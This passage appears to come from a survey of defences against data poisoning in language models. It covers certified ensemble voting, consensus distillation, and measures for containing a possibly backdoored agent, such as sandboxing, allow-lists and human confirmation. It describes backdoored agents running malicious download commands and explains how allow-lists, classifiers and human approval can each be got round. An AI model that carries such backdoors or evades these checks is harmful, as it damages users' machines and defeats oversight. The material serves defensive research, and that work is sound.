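Well-trained classifiers tend to vote for the same label because they choose from a fixed list. Language models can give the same correct answer in many wordings, which splits the vote and weakens the guarantee. Each token also affects all the later ones, so a guarantee for the tenth token is useless if an attacker can change the second. If the models vote token by token, every model must vote on one token before any can start on the next.

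In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapt the method by separating two kinds of guarantee. The first rules out any change to the text, and the second rules out only a particular harmful output. The second is easier to provide because an attacker has to win enough votes for that one output, rather than just change the winner.

They tested this on a task where an agent must choose the right software tool. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shares and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The models' vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. For the median test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the agent choose a different valid tool. Running all the models on one graphics chip took 150 seconds, while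 running a single model took 0.3 seconds. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

Longer text was harder to protect. An ordinary vote among 20 models trained on separate shares of preference data could guarantee that an average of about six tokens would stay the same if an attacker changed one training example. With nine changed examples, the average was below one token. The guarantee against a chosen harmful answer was stronger, covering 20 to 25 tokens with one changed example and eight or nine tokens with nine changed examples.

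The vote did better in practice than the guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with an attack that targeted subjects such as Tesla and Starbucks. The attack succeeded in up to 48.9% of tests on a single model, but in at most 5.7% when 20 models voted.

None of this protects against poison in pretraining. All 500 tool-choosing models started from the same pretrained model, so they could all inherit a backdoor from it and vote for the same malicious output. Ghitu and Wicker list backdoors with triggers as an open problem. A developer would have to pretrain every model separately to extend the guarantee to a web crawl.

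Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, avoid the cost of running many models by training a single model on what the others agree about. They fine-tune one model on each supplier's data, then use all of these models together to write new answers to the training prompts. In the simplest version, the score for each possible next token v is the lowest probability that any model gives it:

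score(v) = min over i of π_i(v)

If one supplier's data raises a token's probability to 90% in one model but another model gives it only 1%, the token's score is 1%, whereas an average would be about 45%. The scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. Finally, a fresh copy of the original model is trained on the new answers.

In one test, two datasets taught a model to end its answers with a joke, but each also taught it a different unwanted opening word. The final model still ended its answers with a joke but mostly stopped using the opening words. The method also reduced hidden preferences for pandas or eagles in a test of subliminal learning.

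The approach has no guarantee like Levine and Feizi's, but it can cope even when every example from one supplier is poisoned. The developer must know which data came from which supplier, and more suppliers must teach the useful behaviour than any one harmful behaviour. These conditions are realistic for purchased fine-tuning data, but not for a web crawl, where one attacker can post on many sites.

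### Using a model that may still be poisoned

If a developer can't find the trigger, can't afford to retrain, or has a repair that fails some of the checks, it can withdraw the model or restrict what the model can do.

Hu and colleagues argue for checking an agent's actions, since nobody can guarantee clean training data. Whatever the trigger is, their agent can harm the user's machine only by running the malicious command. Checking commands is especially useful against triggers such as the company's file path, because removing every such path from the input would stop the agent from doing legitimate work. They recommend several measures:

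| Measure | How it works | Effect on the malicious download |
|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent can reach only the files and services its task requires | The script can do less damage |
| Sandboxed execution | The agent runs in an isolated environment, often with restricted internet access | The download fails, or its effects stay inside |
| Allow-list | The agent can use only approved commands and internet addresses | The attacker's address is not on the list |
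| Human confirmation | A person approves risky actions before they run | The person can refuse |
| Automatic screening | A classifier examines each action before it runs | The classifier can block the command |

Hu and colleagues did not test these measures on their own agents. Their malicious command uses one common program to download a file and another to run it, so an allow-list that permits both programs without restricting addresses would let the attack through. Inspecting the downloaded script once is not enough either, because the attacker can replace it later without changing the model.

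Human confirmation works only if the person notices that something is wrong. Some of the poisoned documents presented the command as a routine installation step, and a busy user might accept the same explanation from an agent. Asking for approval only for risky actions gives people fewer requests to read, but someone has to decide in advance which actions are risky.

The measures are most useful together, but their success rates can't simply be multiplied. A classifier that misses the malicious command once will probably miss it again, because the backdoor produces nearly the same command each time. Isolation has limits too, since an agent that installs software needs some internet access, and one that edits a company's code needs permission to change it.

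### Harm that needs no forbidden action

These restrictions can't stop a slanted answer, because the model needs no special permission to give one. If the developer knows which subject the poison affected, it can keep the model from advising on that subject or require a person to check those answers against other sources. For example, a model that favours one printer brand could still write emails but shouldn't choose the office printers.

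A subtle flaw in code is similarly hard to block, because a coding agent has permission to write code and the flaw may cause harm only after someone has approved the code and run it outside the sandbox. Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command and leave open whether web poison could make an agent write flaws tailored to each project as reliably. Until that is clearer, users of a suspect coding agent should review and test its code as they would a stranger's, although a subtle enough flaw can go unnoticed in both.
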